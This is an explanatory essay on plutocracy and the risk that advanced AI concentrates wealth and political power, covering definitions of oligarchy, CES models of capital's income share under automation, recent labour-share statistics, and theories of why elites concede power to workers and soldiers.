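# Plutocracy and the Ethics of Power in the Age of Advanced AI

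## What plutocracy, power and legitimacy mean, and what is claimed about AI

Plutocracy is rule by the wealthy. The word comes from the Greek *ploutos* (wealth) and *kratos* (power). Historians apply it to city-states, merchant republics and industrial nations where money gave people access to government. Several writers now apply the idea to artificial intelligence. They fear that a few people will own the machines that do most of the world's work, that this ownership will bring political power as well as money, and that nobody will be able to take that power away.

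### Rule by the rich, from Aristotle to Winters

Xenophon reports in *Xenophon in Seven Volumes Vol 4* that Socrates considered a city a plutocracy when only people with taxable property qualified for office. Few modern states would meet this early definition.

In the *Politics*, also published as *A Treatise on Government*, Aristotle sorted governments by how many people rule and whether they rule for the common good or their own. Oligarchy was the rule of a few in the interest of the wealthy. But he thought that people who rule because of their wealth form an oligarchy even where the rich outnumber the poor, although his own scheme might seem to make that a democracy. He considered it an accident that the rich are usually few. In this original sense, oligarchy and plutocracy are the same thing. Later sociologists broadened "oligarchy" to cover any ruling minority, including party officials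 and top bureaucrats, so "plutocracy" is now the clearer word for rule by the wealthy.

Aristotle also described how such a regime becomes hereditary. Men with large fortunes recruit politically minded allies and make laws to suit themselves. As their fortunes grow, they take over all the offices and then pass a law under which sons succeed their fathers.

In *Oligarchy* (2011), the American political scientist Jeffrey Winters returns to the narrow meaning, in which an oligarch is a person whose power rests on an enormous fortune. The fortune also puts the oligarch in danger, because rival magnates, poor majorities and tax collectors all want it. Winters calls the response "wealth defence" and defines oligarchy as the politics of wealth defence. According to a review in the French online journal La Vie des idées, he sorts oligarchies by whether the rich use violence themselves and whether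 they rule through shared institutions or personally. Medieval lords with private armies formed a warring oligarchy, and the Roman Republic was a ruling one. Suharto's Indonesia, where one man governed through fear and reward, was "sultanistic". The United States is his main example of a civil oligarchy, in which the state holds the weapons, the courts protect property, and the rich hire lawyers and lobbyists instead of soldiers.

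Winters's evidence for the American case is mostly about tax. In *Oligarchy in the U.S.A*, he points out that in 2007 the 400 richest Americans paid an effective income tax rate below 17 percent, while the merely affluent members of the top 1 percent paid nearly 24 percent. The affluent have education, connections and high turnout, and they far outnumber the 400. If those things decided tax policy, he reasons, the affluent would have done better than the 400, so something peculiar to vast wealth must explain the difference. But people at the very top take much of their income as capital gains, which US law taxes at a lower rate for everybody, so one would still have to show that the super-rich secured that rate.

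A reviewer in La Vie des idées makes the more basic objection that if great fortunes and good tax lawyers are enough to make an oligarchy, it is hard to name an unequal society that isn't one. The reviewer would speak of "oligarchic elements" in a country like the United States and reserve "oligarchy" for systems whose main feature is rule by the rich. That seems right, and it is a reason to use a stricter definition than Winters does. A plutocracy, then, is a political order in which, to a greater or lesser degree, wealth rather than equal citizenship decides who governs or whose wishes become policy.

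### Rich, influential, in office, irremovable

Arguments about billionaires slide easily between four conditions, and a person can be in one without the others.

Under Ukraine's 2021 law, being rich is not enough to make someone an oligarch. A person must meet at least three of four conditions: taking part in public life, having a significant impact on the media, controlling a monopoly, and holding assets worth more than $83 million (Karnowski and Szufel, 2025, *Ukrainian-style oligarchic economies*). More than 100 Ukrainians met the asset condition, but each also had to meet at least two others to count as an oligarch. Those who qualify are barred from funding political parties or bidding for valuable state assets in privatisations.

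You have influence if your wanting a policy makes it more likely. Winters gives the example of the fight over the US estate tax. Many Americans worth between $5 million and $15 million wanted a higher exemption, which would have spared them, and would have accepted a higher rate on the fortunes above it. The very richest wanted no tax at all or, failing that, a lower rate, even if it meant a lower exemption, and they won. Michael Graetz and Ian Shapiro, whose history of the episode Winters draws on, thought that campaign contributions had mattered little and that three decades of funding for think tanks had mattered more, by changing what politicians thought reasonable.

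Holding office is a source of power distinct from wealth. In an interview with Omar Ocampo, a researcher at the Institute for Policy Studies, Winters said that a president is tremendously powerful and need not be wealthy. A president loses that power on leaving office, while an oligarch loses power only by losing the fortune. Winters also told Ocampo that rich people can choose how to use their wealth. They can stay out of politics, or spend money on reducing the concentration of wealth.

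The last condition is being beyond removal, so that no election, court, strike, revolt or rival can end a person's power. Someone can be rich, influential and a head of government without meeting this condition. Silvio Berlusconi used a business empire to become prime minister of Italy and then used the office to protect his fortune, but Italian voters still turned him out in 2006. Entrenchment is the use of present power to make its later loss unlikely, and Berlusconi had little success at it. The most serious version of the claim about AI is that its owners would succeed in entrenching themselves.

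### Power, capture and legitimacy

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt a definition from the German sociologist Max Weber, under which an actor has power if it can secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. Political power is the part that concerns government, namely the ability to decide the binding rules others live under or to keep a matter from being decided. The second ability is easy to overlook, and money is often used to exercise it. For example, lobbyists may stop a tax bill from reaching the floor, which leaves no vote to count afterwards.

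Elite capture is narrower than plutocracy because it does not require the elite to control the national government. It happens when a small group takes most of the gains from a resource, a technology or an institution, or bends its rules in the group's favour. *Decentralised targeting of transfer programmes* (Mookherjee, 2023) reviews research which found that large landowners in the Indian state of Maharashtra discouraged the poor from taking up work under a government job guarantee, because the scheme would have raised the wages the landowners had to pay. Capture tends to be worse where land is more unequally divided, though studies in West Bengal and Indonesia found rather little of it. *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, 2020) found that when aid reached countries that depend heavily on it, deposits rose sharply in offshore banking centres known for secrecy,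 but not in other financial centres. The pattern implies that about 7.5 percent of the aid leaked away.

Legitimacy has two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates. In the descriptive sense, which comes from Weber, a ruler is legitimate if people believe that the ruler has the right to rule. In the normative sense the ruler must actually have that right. Picture a general who seizes power in a coup, closes parliament and jails the opposition, and whom most of the country reveres as its rightful leader. The general has legitimacy in the descriptive sense and, on most accounts of what confers a right to rule, lacks it in the normative one. (Philosophers disagree about those accounts; some look to consent, others to procedures or results.)

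In the Indian villages with the most unequal landholding, where capture was worst, surveys found that poor people expressed more trust in their landlords. Mookherjee suggests that these villagers may have relied more on their landlords in times of need. If dependence can produce trust, then the popularity of a future class of AI owners would be weak evidence that they had any right to their power.

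### The claim about AI

People who agree on little else have made the claim. The economist Paul Krugman is one: Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that AI is arriving in a society already very unequal in wealth and political power, and that this will magnify the harm it does. The columnist Joel Kotkin, in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), accuses "tech oligarchs" of using AI to consolidate their economic and political power. The fullest statement is 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, from a nonprofit that advises people on careers. Its subject is broader than plutocracy, since it also covers coups, but the part about wealth comes down to four links:

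1. AI enriches people who are already at the top.
2. Their wealth buys them political power.
3. That power entrenches itself.
4. The result is wrong even if everyone else lives well.

The enrichment claim concerns the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than workers. When a machine can do a job more cheaply than a person, money that was paid in wages goes to the machine's owner. 80,000 Hours adds that owners would need fewer people for large projects. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and a comparable effort might one day need only a handful of managers and many AI systems. But competition between AI companies could pass much of the gain to customers through lower prices. Economic models can show which conditions favour each outcome, and company records show who owns the firms.

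The idea that wealth buys political power is the oldest of the four and has the most data behind it. The data come from statistical studies of whose wishes become law, election accounts, and experiments on whether the owner of an AI system can shift its users' opinions. One doubt is that the rich disagree with each other. Winters himself holds that oligarchs have no common interest on many policies, so their influence on those policies is small or cancels out. La Vie des idées doubts that it cancels out, and names Switzerland, Austria and Georgia as places where one billionaire had gone into politics with no rival billionaire on the other side.

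AI might change entrenchment most, but this is also where there is the least direct evidence. Rulers have always needed workers, who could strike, and soldiers, who could refuse to shoot. 80,000 Hours argues that if machines did all economic and military work, ordinary people would have no labour to withhold and no force to threaten with. It adds that human dictators die, while a government run by AI systems might carry on a dictator's values indefinitely. No such society has existed, so the relevant evidence comes from political theory about why rulers share power and from the history of wealthy elites that kept or lost power.

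The last link is a moral claim, so data cannot establish it. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, described the hard case in an interview with the organization. In her scenario, elections continue, the candidate who offers voters the best material benefits wins, and people go along with it because they are getting rich. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everybody else believes. Anyone who objects to this needs a reason other than poverty, and giving one takes philosophical argument.

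The links can fail independently, with different results. If AI makes the richest people richer but they cannot use their money to buy policy, the country is a very unequal democracy. If they can buy policy but voters can reverse it at the next election, the country is a kind of plutocracy that Americans and Italians have seen before and partly reversed.

The strength of the argument depends on what AI can do. As of late 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents. Given a goal, they plan the steps, write and run programs, use other software and check the results, alone or in large teams. They can often complete software jobs that would take a skilled engineer a full day. They have solved open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the companies that build them. This is still short of full automation, in which machines can do every economically useful task at least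 as well and as cheaply as people.

Earlier machines replaced narrower kinds of work. 80,000 Hours gives the examples of the water mill, which replaced hand milling, and the spinning jenny, which replaced hand spinning. Such inventions shifted power, as when factory machines moved it from landowners to capitalists, but a displaced spinner could in principle move to work that no machine could do. A system that handles mental work in general may be able to learn the next job as well. Nobody knows when, or whether, automation will become complete. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave even odds that machines could do all human *tasks* by 2047, but even odds that all human *occupations* would be automated only by 2116. The questions are similar but the answers are 69 years apart, so neither date deserves much trust.

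### Plutocracy, dictatorship and loss of control

A dictator's power comes from control of the state, especially its armed forces, while a plutocrat's comes from property. The two can merge, as they did under Suharto, but they call for different safeguards. A law on campaign spending, for example, does nothing about a president who controls an army of autonomous weapons. Dictatorship may also be the more likely danger. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes through the leader of an AI company alone come to about 8 percent, mainly because the company's own government can see the threat coming and has the means to stop it. The figures rest largely on gut feeling, as nonplus acknowledges. They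 also leave out a plutocracy of several thousand rich families in a country that still holds elections, which is closer to what Aristotle and Winters had in mind.

Loss of control is a different danger, in which AI systems pursue ends that no human chose and their owners are as powerless as everyone else. The plutocracy claim assumes instead that the machines do what their owners want. Policy Circle's *AI oligarchy could break democracy’s old bargain* reports that the Oxford political economist Jean-Paul Carvalho illustrates this with a television cartoon in which a super-intelligent yogurt takes over the United States government. Carvalho reads the yogurt as the elite that AI creates, with the machine only as that elite's tool, though many viewers took it as a joke about rogue AI. The estimates by nonplus likewise assume that engineers have solved the alignment problem, the problem of making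 AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. Solving it would remove much of the danger of losing control to machines, but it would do nothing to stop a plutocracy. It might even make one more likely, since, as 80,000 Hours notes, people who distrust their own AI systems have a reason not to try to seize power with them.

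## Economic models: who receives the income when machines do the work

The claim that AI will enrich people who are already rich depends on how much of national income goes to the owners of capital, and on how few of them there are. Capital here means everything productive except labour, such as factories, houses, scissors and computer chips. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next.

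Piketty starts from the fact that the rich save a larger share of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, American universities with larger endowments tended to earn higher returns on them. Piketty argues that this is because large funds can hire better managers and choose from more investments. The capital of the rich therefore grows faster than everyone else's. As it accumulates, capital's share of national income also rises, and the gap widens until war destroys the fortunes or heirs squander them.

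In December 2025 Trammell and Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty was wrong about the past but that full automation would make his thesis true. (Philip Trammell is an economist at Stanford and the research group Epoch, and Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster.) They mostly accept the part about saving and returns. But concentrated ownership causes much income inequality only if the thing owned earns a large share of national income. Two private firms produce 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, for example, but this makes hardly anyone poorer. So the dispute is about whether capital's share of income rises when the rich accumulate more capital.

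The total income of capital owners might fall as they accumulate more capital. Suppose a few families own every oasis in a desert. Any one family can earn more by digging another well, but if they all keep digging, the price of water eventually drops so far that together they earn less than before, despite having far more water to sell. Hammers work the same way as long as people have to swing them. Each extra hammer is worth less than the one before, and each worker's labor is worth more.

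### How one number decides the split

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily machines replace labour. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 2. Economists often put this number into a formula called the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

Y = [a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r]^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/elasticity

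Y is output, K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets capital's weight. In a competitive market, a machine earns what one more machine would add to output, which is a·(Y/K)^(1−r). A worker likewise earns (1 − a)·(Y/L)^(1−r). Multiply the first expression by K and the second by L to get the total income of each side, then divide one by the other. Y cancels out, leaving

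capital income / labour income = (a/(1 − a))·(K/L)^r

The effect of more capital per worker on capital's share of income depends on the sign of r. If the elasticity is below 1, r is negative and the share falls. If the elasticity is above 1, r is positive and the share rises. If the elasticity is exactly 1, r is zero and the share stays the same.

Suppose a = 0.4 and K, L and Y all start at 1, so owners receive 0.40 and workers 0.60. Capital then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same.

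| Elasticity | r | Output | Owners' income | Workers' income | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.56 | 0.10 | 1.46 | 6% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.51 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.48 | 2.36 | 1.12 | 68% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the owners have ten times as many machines but earn a quarter of their old income. At an elasticity of 2, they receive more than two thirds of all income. Wages still rise in all three cases. Even at an elasticity of 2, workers earn almost twice what they did before, so people who own nothing can become more prosperous while capital's share of income grows.

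If the true elasticity is low, the enormous growth in capital per worker since the Industrial Revolution should have cut capital's share to 6 percent long ago. The usual explanation for why it didn't is that L should count workers' effectiveness as well as their number. Most inventions save labour, which has the same effect as adding workers. Effective labour has therefore grown along with capital, and K/L in the formula has stayed roughly level.

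### Why economists rejected the thesis for the past

In Piketty's model, slower economic growth raises the amount of capital relative to income. A country that saves 10 percent of its income and grows 2 percent a year ends up with capital worth five years' income. If growth drops to 1 percent, that rises to ten years' income. But as the economist Devesh Raval points out, the increase raises capital's share of income only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1.

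Most of the evidence puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker also tend to have smaller capital shares. If the elasticity were above 1, accumulating machines would have been enough to keep an economy growing, and each new invention would have permanently raised its growth rate. The leading economies have instead grown at a fairly steady rate for centuries.

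Piketty's evidence came from Britain and France, where capital was scarcer relative to output in the mid-twentieth century and its share of income was also lower. Both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, which could explain the low share even if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor was not high.

The most damaging criticism concerned housing. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, studied the G7 countries from 1948 to 2010 and subtracted depreciation, the value that capital loses each year through wear and obsolescence. Housing's share of net income rose from about 3 percent to 9 percent, while the share of all other private capital fell from 23 percent to 20 percent. The rise that Piketty described therefore came from housing, and Rognlie attributes it to scarce land and expensive construction. This is nearly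 the opposite of the explanation that capital's share rises because capital is abundant. Rognlie also showed that the elasticity after depreciation is always lower than the elasticity before it, so Piketty's argument required a higher value than most readers had noticed.

In a reply excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, Piketty said that he did not believe in the basic textbook model, and that things would be "almost as bad" even if it were true. Another reply, from the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, matters more for AI. They argued that Rognlie's distinction loses much of its force when capital's gains come from a new technology that has made capital cheaper (Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, 2014).

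### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel accept the critics' account of history, and they think it makes the future more worrying. Accumulation used to correct itself because machines needed people. A robot that could swing a hammer, repair itself and build another robot would remove that need. Once workers are no longer the bottleneck, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises above 1, machines stay useful as they multiply, and capital's share of income moves towards 100 percent.

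This would happen even if some jobs survived, as long as each had a machine-made alternative that customers regarded as fairly close. Otherwise people might buy so much from human workers that labour kept a large share of income. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, takes that possibility seriously. In an experiment he described to Patel in June 2026, people offered much more real money for a single art print by a person than for one made by AI. When the researchers said that there would be 500 copies, the price of the human print dropped a lot and the price of the AI print didn't change. Buyers seem to have been paying for a connection with the artist. Imas suspects that patients would likewise pay for a doctor to deliver a diagnosis in person, even if software did the rest of the work.

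A good's share of the economy can fall even as its quantity grows. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, because the price of transistors fell faster than their number rose. Trammell conceded in the same conversation that full automation of everything except human services could raise or lower capital's share of income.

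He still expects it to rise. A medieval Mongolian economist who imagined automation might have predicted that people would soon have all the yurts, yogurt and horse transport they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny. Trammell adds that someone who never tires of owning more capital will save more than someone who likes ballet, and will eventually own most of the wealth. These are reasonable guesses about demand for goods that nobody has invented yet, but Imas complains that economists lack good data even on demand for existing goods.

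### Why a rising share might stop rising

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) grants that AI could push the elasticity above 1 and that capital's share would then rise, but he argues that the share need not approach 100 percent. People keep adding machines only while the return covers what savers want for waiting, perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year, plus the value the machines lose each year. If the return on the next machine drops below that total, accumulation stops and capital's share levels off.

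The CES example can produce either result. With illustrative values of 2 for the elasticity and 0.4 for a, the return on one more machine is 16 percent plus 24 percent divided by the square root of K/L. The return is 40 percent when K/L is 1 and falls as machines accumulate, but it never drops below 16 percent.

- Suppose savers want 3 percent and machines lose 7 percent of their value a year. The hurdle is 10 percent, the return always clears it, and capital grows without limit. Its share reaches 87 percent when K/L has grown a hundredfold and 95 percent when it has grown a thousandfold.
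- Suppose savers want 3 percent and machines lose 27 percent. The hurdle is 30 percent, and accumulation stops when K/L is about 2.9. Capital's share stays at about 53 percent.

Albrecht considers depreciation of 30 percent plausible for the newest AI hardware, because a chip loses value when a better one comes out, even if it still works. Trammell and Patel cite the same rate for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. Power stations and factory buildings last much longer, so the rate for a whole automated economy would presumably be lower. But the rapid progress that makes machines good substitutes for people also makes last year's machines obsolete, and Albrecht is right that these two effects work in opposite directions.

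Fast depreciation also matters for a reason that goes back to Rognlie. In the case where accumulation stops, owners spend nine tenths of their income on replacing machines. Their share of net income, which is what remains after replacement, is only about 10 percent, down from 18 percent at the start. Capital's share of gross income can therefore keep rising while owners have a smaller share of net income to spend on themselves or on elections.

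The day after Albrecht's reply appeared, Trammell and Patel added a note to their essay explaining that by "full automation" they mean that machines can make everything, or a close substitute for it, *and* that capital is abundant. This answers the objection logically, since abundance is now part of the definition, but it leaves open whether an economy whose machines age quickly would ever reach full automation in this sense.

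### Who owns the machines

A capital share well below 100 percent could still produce enormous fortunes, depending on who owns the capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give these figures for the United States:

| | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 |
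| Wealth | 0.75 |
| Shares in public companies | over 0.9 |

If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth were invested in the same mix of assets, the American Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. The highest on record in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think 0.95 more likely than 0.75, because the rich own more of the assets that automation would favour. Their figure is a guess, but the richest 1 percent of American households do own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, while the poorest half own 1 percent.

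If all capital were as concentrated as company shares are, the top 1 percent would receive about 22 percent of national income from capital when the capital share was 40 percent. They would receive about 29 percent if the capital share settled at 53 percent, as in the example with fast depreciation, and 54 percent if it reached 100 percent. These figures are somewhat too high, since other assets are more evenly spread. Still, the richest would gain a great deal even if labour's share stayed well above zero.

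Housing is the main asset that is more evenly spread, and it makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel expect it to be a bad investment. A cheap house in Kansas City does nothing to help build robots or run data centres, and trillionaires won't want to live in it. Most of its value comes from the building, which ages, or from being near other people, which would matter less if nobody commuted to work. The land itself is worth little, and the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. This would reverse the pattern Rognlie found, in which housing was the kind of capital that gained. This part of the essay rests most on intuition, and people may well go on paying to live near their friends.

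Young companies built around AI might be the best investment, but ordinary savers mostly can't buy into them while they remain private. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. One reason is that more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge, so small investors offer less than a big fund that can send in experts. In a very unequal world, a firm would also have little reason to pay to list its shares just to raise small sums from everyone else. But by June 2026 Trammell was less worried about this. He told Patel that owning a slice of the whole market was already fairly easy, that AI might cut the cost of going public, and that he expected access to widen in the long run.

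Small differences in returns matter because they compound. Suppose a family owns 1 percent of a country's wealth, and its fortune grows 8 percent a year while the country's total wealth grows with the economy at 5 percent. Each year the family's share is multiplied by 1.08/1.05, so it reaches 10 percent after about 82 years. If the fortune grew only 6 percent a year, this would take about 243 years. If it grew 8 percent but the family began spending an extra 3 percent of it each year, the family's share would stop rising.

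Spending of this kind is one reason the Rockefellers don't own America. Heirs squandered money or gave it away, and before index funds existed, a family that wanted its fortune to grow as fast as the economy had to guess which companies would matter in fifty years. New industries also made new people rich. Trammell and Patel think full automation would weaken all these checks. If machines founded and ran the new companies, the profits would go to whoever owned the machines. Trusts can already stop heirs from spending the principal, and AI trustees might enforce such terms more strictly.

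Without wages, inheritance would matter more than it does today. Most young people now start with little, earn wages, save, and live on their savings when they are old. If that were no longer possible, how rich a child was compared with others would depend on the parents' wealth and how much of it they passed on. A family that spent its fortune could hardly earn it back. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep global tax on capital could keep inequality within bounds, while Albrecht argues that workers would pay much of such a tax through lower wages.

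### Poor countries

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers who produced little, and they could make those workers much more productive by importing machinery and know-how. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 2021 that this would no longer work if capital could replace labour, because a large workforce would no longer be an advantage. Countries' incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they started with.

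Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income. Foreigners also own many of the resources in poor countries (about half in South Africa). The owners of the machines would live abroad too, out of reach of local voters and tax collectors.

Imas sees a more hopeful possibility. Electricity transformed every industry without making the power companies rulers of the world, because most of the benefit went to the people who used it. If AI models that anyone can download stay only six to nine months behind the best ones, Nigerian firms could benefit in the same way, much as Nigerians took up mobile banking faster than Germans did. Trammell advises poor countries to start buying shares in the world economy now, perhaps through a state investment fund. If returns become very high, even modest savings would pay for a lot of consumption.

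### What the statistics show so far

Workers in the US nonfarm business sector received 52.7 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output per hour had grown 2.4 percent in a year, while hourly pay had grown 0.7 percent after inflation. On a broader Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024) reports a UN agency's figures showing that labour income has also lagged behind productivity worldwide, by about five percentage points over the period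 they cover.

Most of the decline in the American labor share predates current AI systems, so it does not by itself show the CES formula coming true. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the share was 63.9 percent in early 2000. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that it has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, and ChatGPT came out only in late 2022. The official series probably also overstates the fall because of how it estimates self-employed workers' earnings. Phillips quotes a JPMorgan economist who finds that returns on capital have been unusually high since the pandemic. If owners were gaining simply by accumulating machines, returns should be falling. High returns fit better with improved technology or with companies charging higher markups over their costs, and Rognlie found that such markups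 explained most of the earlier swings in the American capital share outside housing.

Studies of AI's effect on particular occupations disagree about whether it appears mainly in wages or in employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used records of how people use the AI system Claude to sort 321 occupations by their exposure to AI. After 2023, real wages in the most exposed occupations grew 6.7 percentage points less than in the others, while employment didn't measurably change. The lowest-paid workers lost most. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found the effect more in jobs than in pay. In data from the largest American payroll company, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady.

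The wage study is the weaker of the two. *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story by 凤凰网科技, reports that only 11 of the study's 321 occupations counted as highly exposed. In the same article, the economist Ben Zipperer objected that cheaper software might free up money for hiring elsewhere. Wages in other occupations would then rise, and programmers would seem to be falling behind even if their own pay had not suffered. Daron Acemoglu of MIT saw no convincing evidence yet that AI had affected wages in any industry or group, though he saw growing evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs.

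His colleague David Autor doubts that exposure alone can predict who loses. Over the past 40 years, computers changed the work of both accounting clerks and stock clerks. The number of accounting clerks fell 32 percent and their wages rose 39 percent, while the number of stock clerks rose 175 percent and their wages fell 13 percent. He thinks much depends on whether a machine takes over the expert part of a job or makes the job easier for newcomers to enter.

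## Political theory and scenarios: rulers who no longer need workers, soldiers or officials

A few people can own most of a country and still need millions of workers, soldiers and officials to run it. The fear that AI would entrench its owners is based on the ideas that rulers shared power because they needed these people and that machines would end that need.

### Why elites share power

The best-known version of the first idea comes from *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2005), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. The book starts from a conflict of interest. Most citizens want democracy and elites oppose it, because it gives the majority political power, including control over taxes. An elite facing unrest can repress it, make concessions, or do nothing and hope it passes. It makes concessions when the other two options look worse.

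Suppose that the elite would lose 20 by conceding and 30 by using repression. If it does nothing, there is a 50 percent chance of a revolt in which it loses 100, so its expected loss is 50. Conceding is its best option. Now suppose that automation cuts the loss from repression to 5 and the chance of revolt to 5 percent. Repression and doing nothing now each carry an expected loss of 5, so the elite no longer has a reason to concede.

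| | Concede | Repress | Do nothing | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 20 | 30 | 50 | Concede |
| Only repression gets cheaper | 20 | 5 | 50 | Repress |
| Only revolt gets less likely | 20 | 30 | 5 | Do nothing |
| Both change | 20 | 5 | 5 | Repress or do nothing |

The public gets its concession only while repression costs more than 20 and the chance of revolt is above 20 percent, so either change alone is enough to end it.

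A richer elite has more to lose from a revolt, which helps the public a little. If a revolt would cost the elite 1,000, even a 5 percent chance of one is an expected loss of 50, so conceding is again better than doing nothing, but still worse than repression at a cost of 5. AI could also make concessions cheaper. If machines produced so much that housing and feeding everyone cost the elite only 2, it would concede rather than repress.

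The theory mainly explains why elites grant the vote instead of just making payments. Unrest comes and goes, and it is most likely when people have little to lose, as in a recession. Suppose a crowd of protesters demands 2 a year for ten years. The elite can promise this, but it can stop paying next year, when the crowd has gone home. The protesters know this, so they value the promise at about 2 rather than 20. Giving people the vote solves the problem because they can then renew the payment themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that large increases in redistribution followed the extension of the vote in Britain, France and Sweden. An elite that could easily suppress unrest would never need to make its promises believable, so it could pay everybody a comfortable income and keep the right to stop.

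Elites in today's rich democracies accepted democracy long ago, so they would now have to overturn it. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that redistribution under democracy gives the rich a motive for a coup. The motive is stronger in very unequal societies, which may swing back and forth between democracy and dictatorship. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe a slower process without a coup, in which inequality gives the wealthy more influence, the weakened democracy redistributes less, and inequality grows further.

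How often elites really reason this way is disputed. In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Treisman went through the democratisations since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choices by rulers could explain at most a third of them. In the rest, rulers were trying to keep power and blundered, for instance by calling an election they expected to win. This is mildly good news, since machines that lower the cost of repression will not necessarily stop rulers from misjudging their position. (Better advice from AI might.)

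### Taxes and labour

Drago and Laine (2025) apply similar reasoning to money in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think states and companies look after ordinary people because these people bring in revenue and can threaten those in charge by voting or revolting. A government that lives on its citizens' earnings benefits from building schools, roads and honest courts, because productive people pay more tax. Software companies offer scarce engineers free meals and laundry for much the same reason. Once machines do the work, spending on people no longer brings a return.

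People might still prefer humans in some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine argue in The Intelligence Curse that parents' wishes would not be enough, because the state pays for schools and would no longer earn anything by doing so.

They also propose that the curse is taking hold if rich countries come to depend on taxes from AI companies as much as Norway or Saudi Arabia depends on oil. Norway gets about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75 percent. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

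The argument overstates how much governments resemble businesses. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that the link between taxation and representation matters much, and cites Mitt Romney's remark about the 47 percent of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those people could still vote. Pensioners are an even better example. Most have stopped working and cannot strike, yet democracies spend enormous sums on them. One could reply that workers support pensions because they expect to grow old themselves, and that nobody who owns a robot factory expects to become unemployed. Even so, votes clearly get people benefits that their labour does not.

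Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument beyond taxes. People control institutions explicitly, through votes and consumer choices, but they also influence them without trying, because economies, states and cultures have needed human beings to function. This second kind of influence shrinks as each company and ministry replaces people with cheaper systems for ordinary commercial reasons, without anyone having to plot it.

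Kulveit and his co-authors think that this could end with all humans losing control, owners included. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* grants that power could pass to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials, but finds little reason to think they would then lose it too, provided their AI systems do what they are told. This objection seems right, and it doesn't affect the part of the argument that concerns plutocracy, which is that power could pass to a small group.

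### Soldiers and officials

The cost of repression depends heavily on whether soldiers obey. In the example, the cost of 30 could consist of 5 for troops and equipment and an expected loss of 25 from disobedience, if there is a one in four chance that the soldiers refuse to fire or change sides and the regime then loses 100. Machines that always obeyed would remove the expected loss and reduce the cost to 5.

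In August 1991, Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in Moscow. Their special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. But such refusals don't always stop a crackdown. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters. The army cleared Tiananmen Square without him, and he went to prison.

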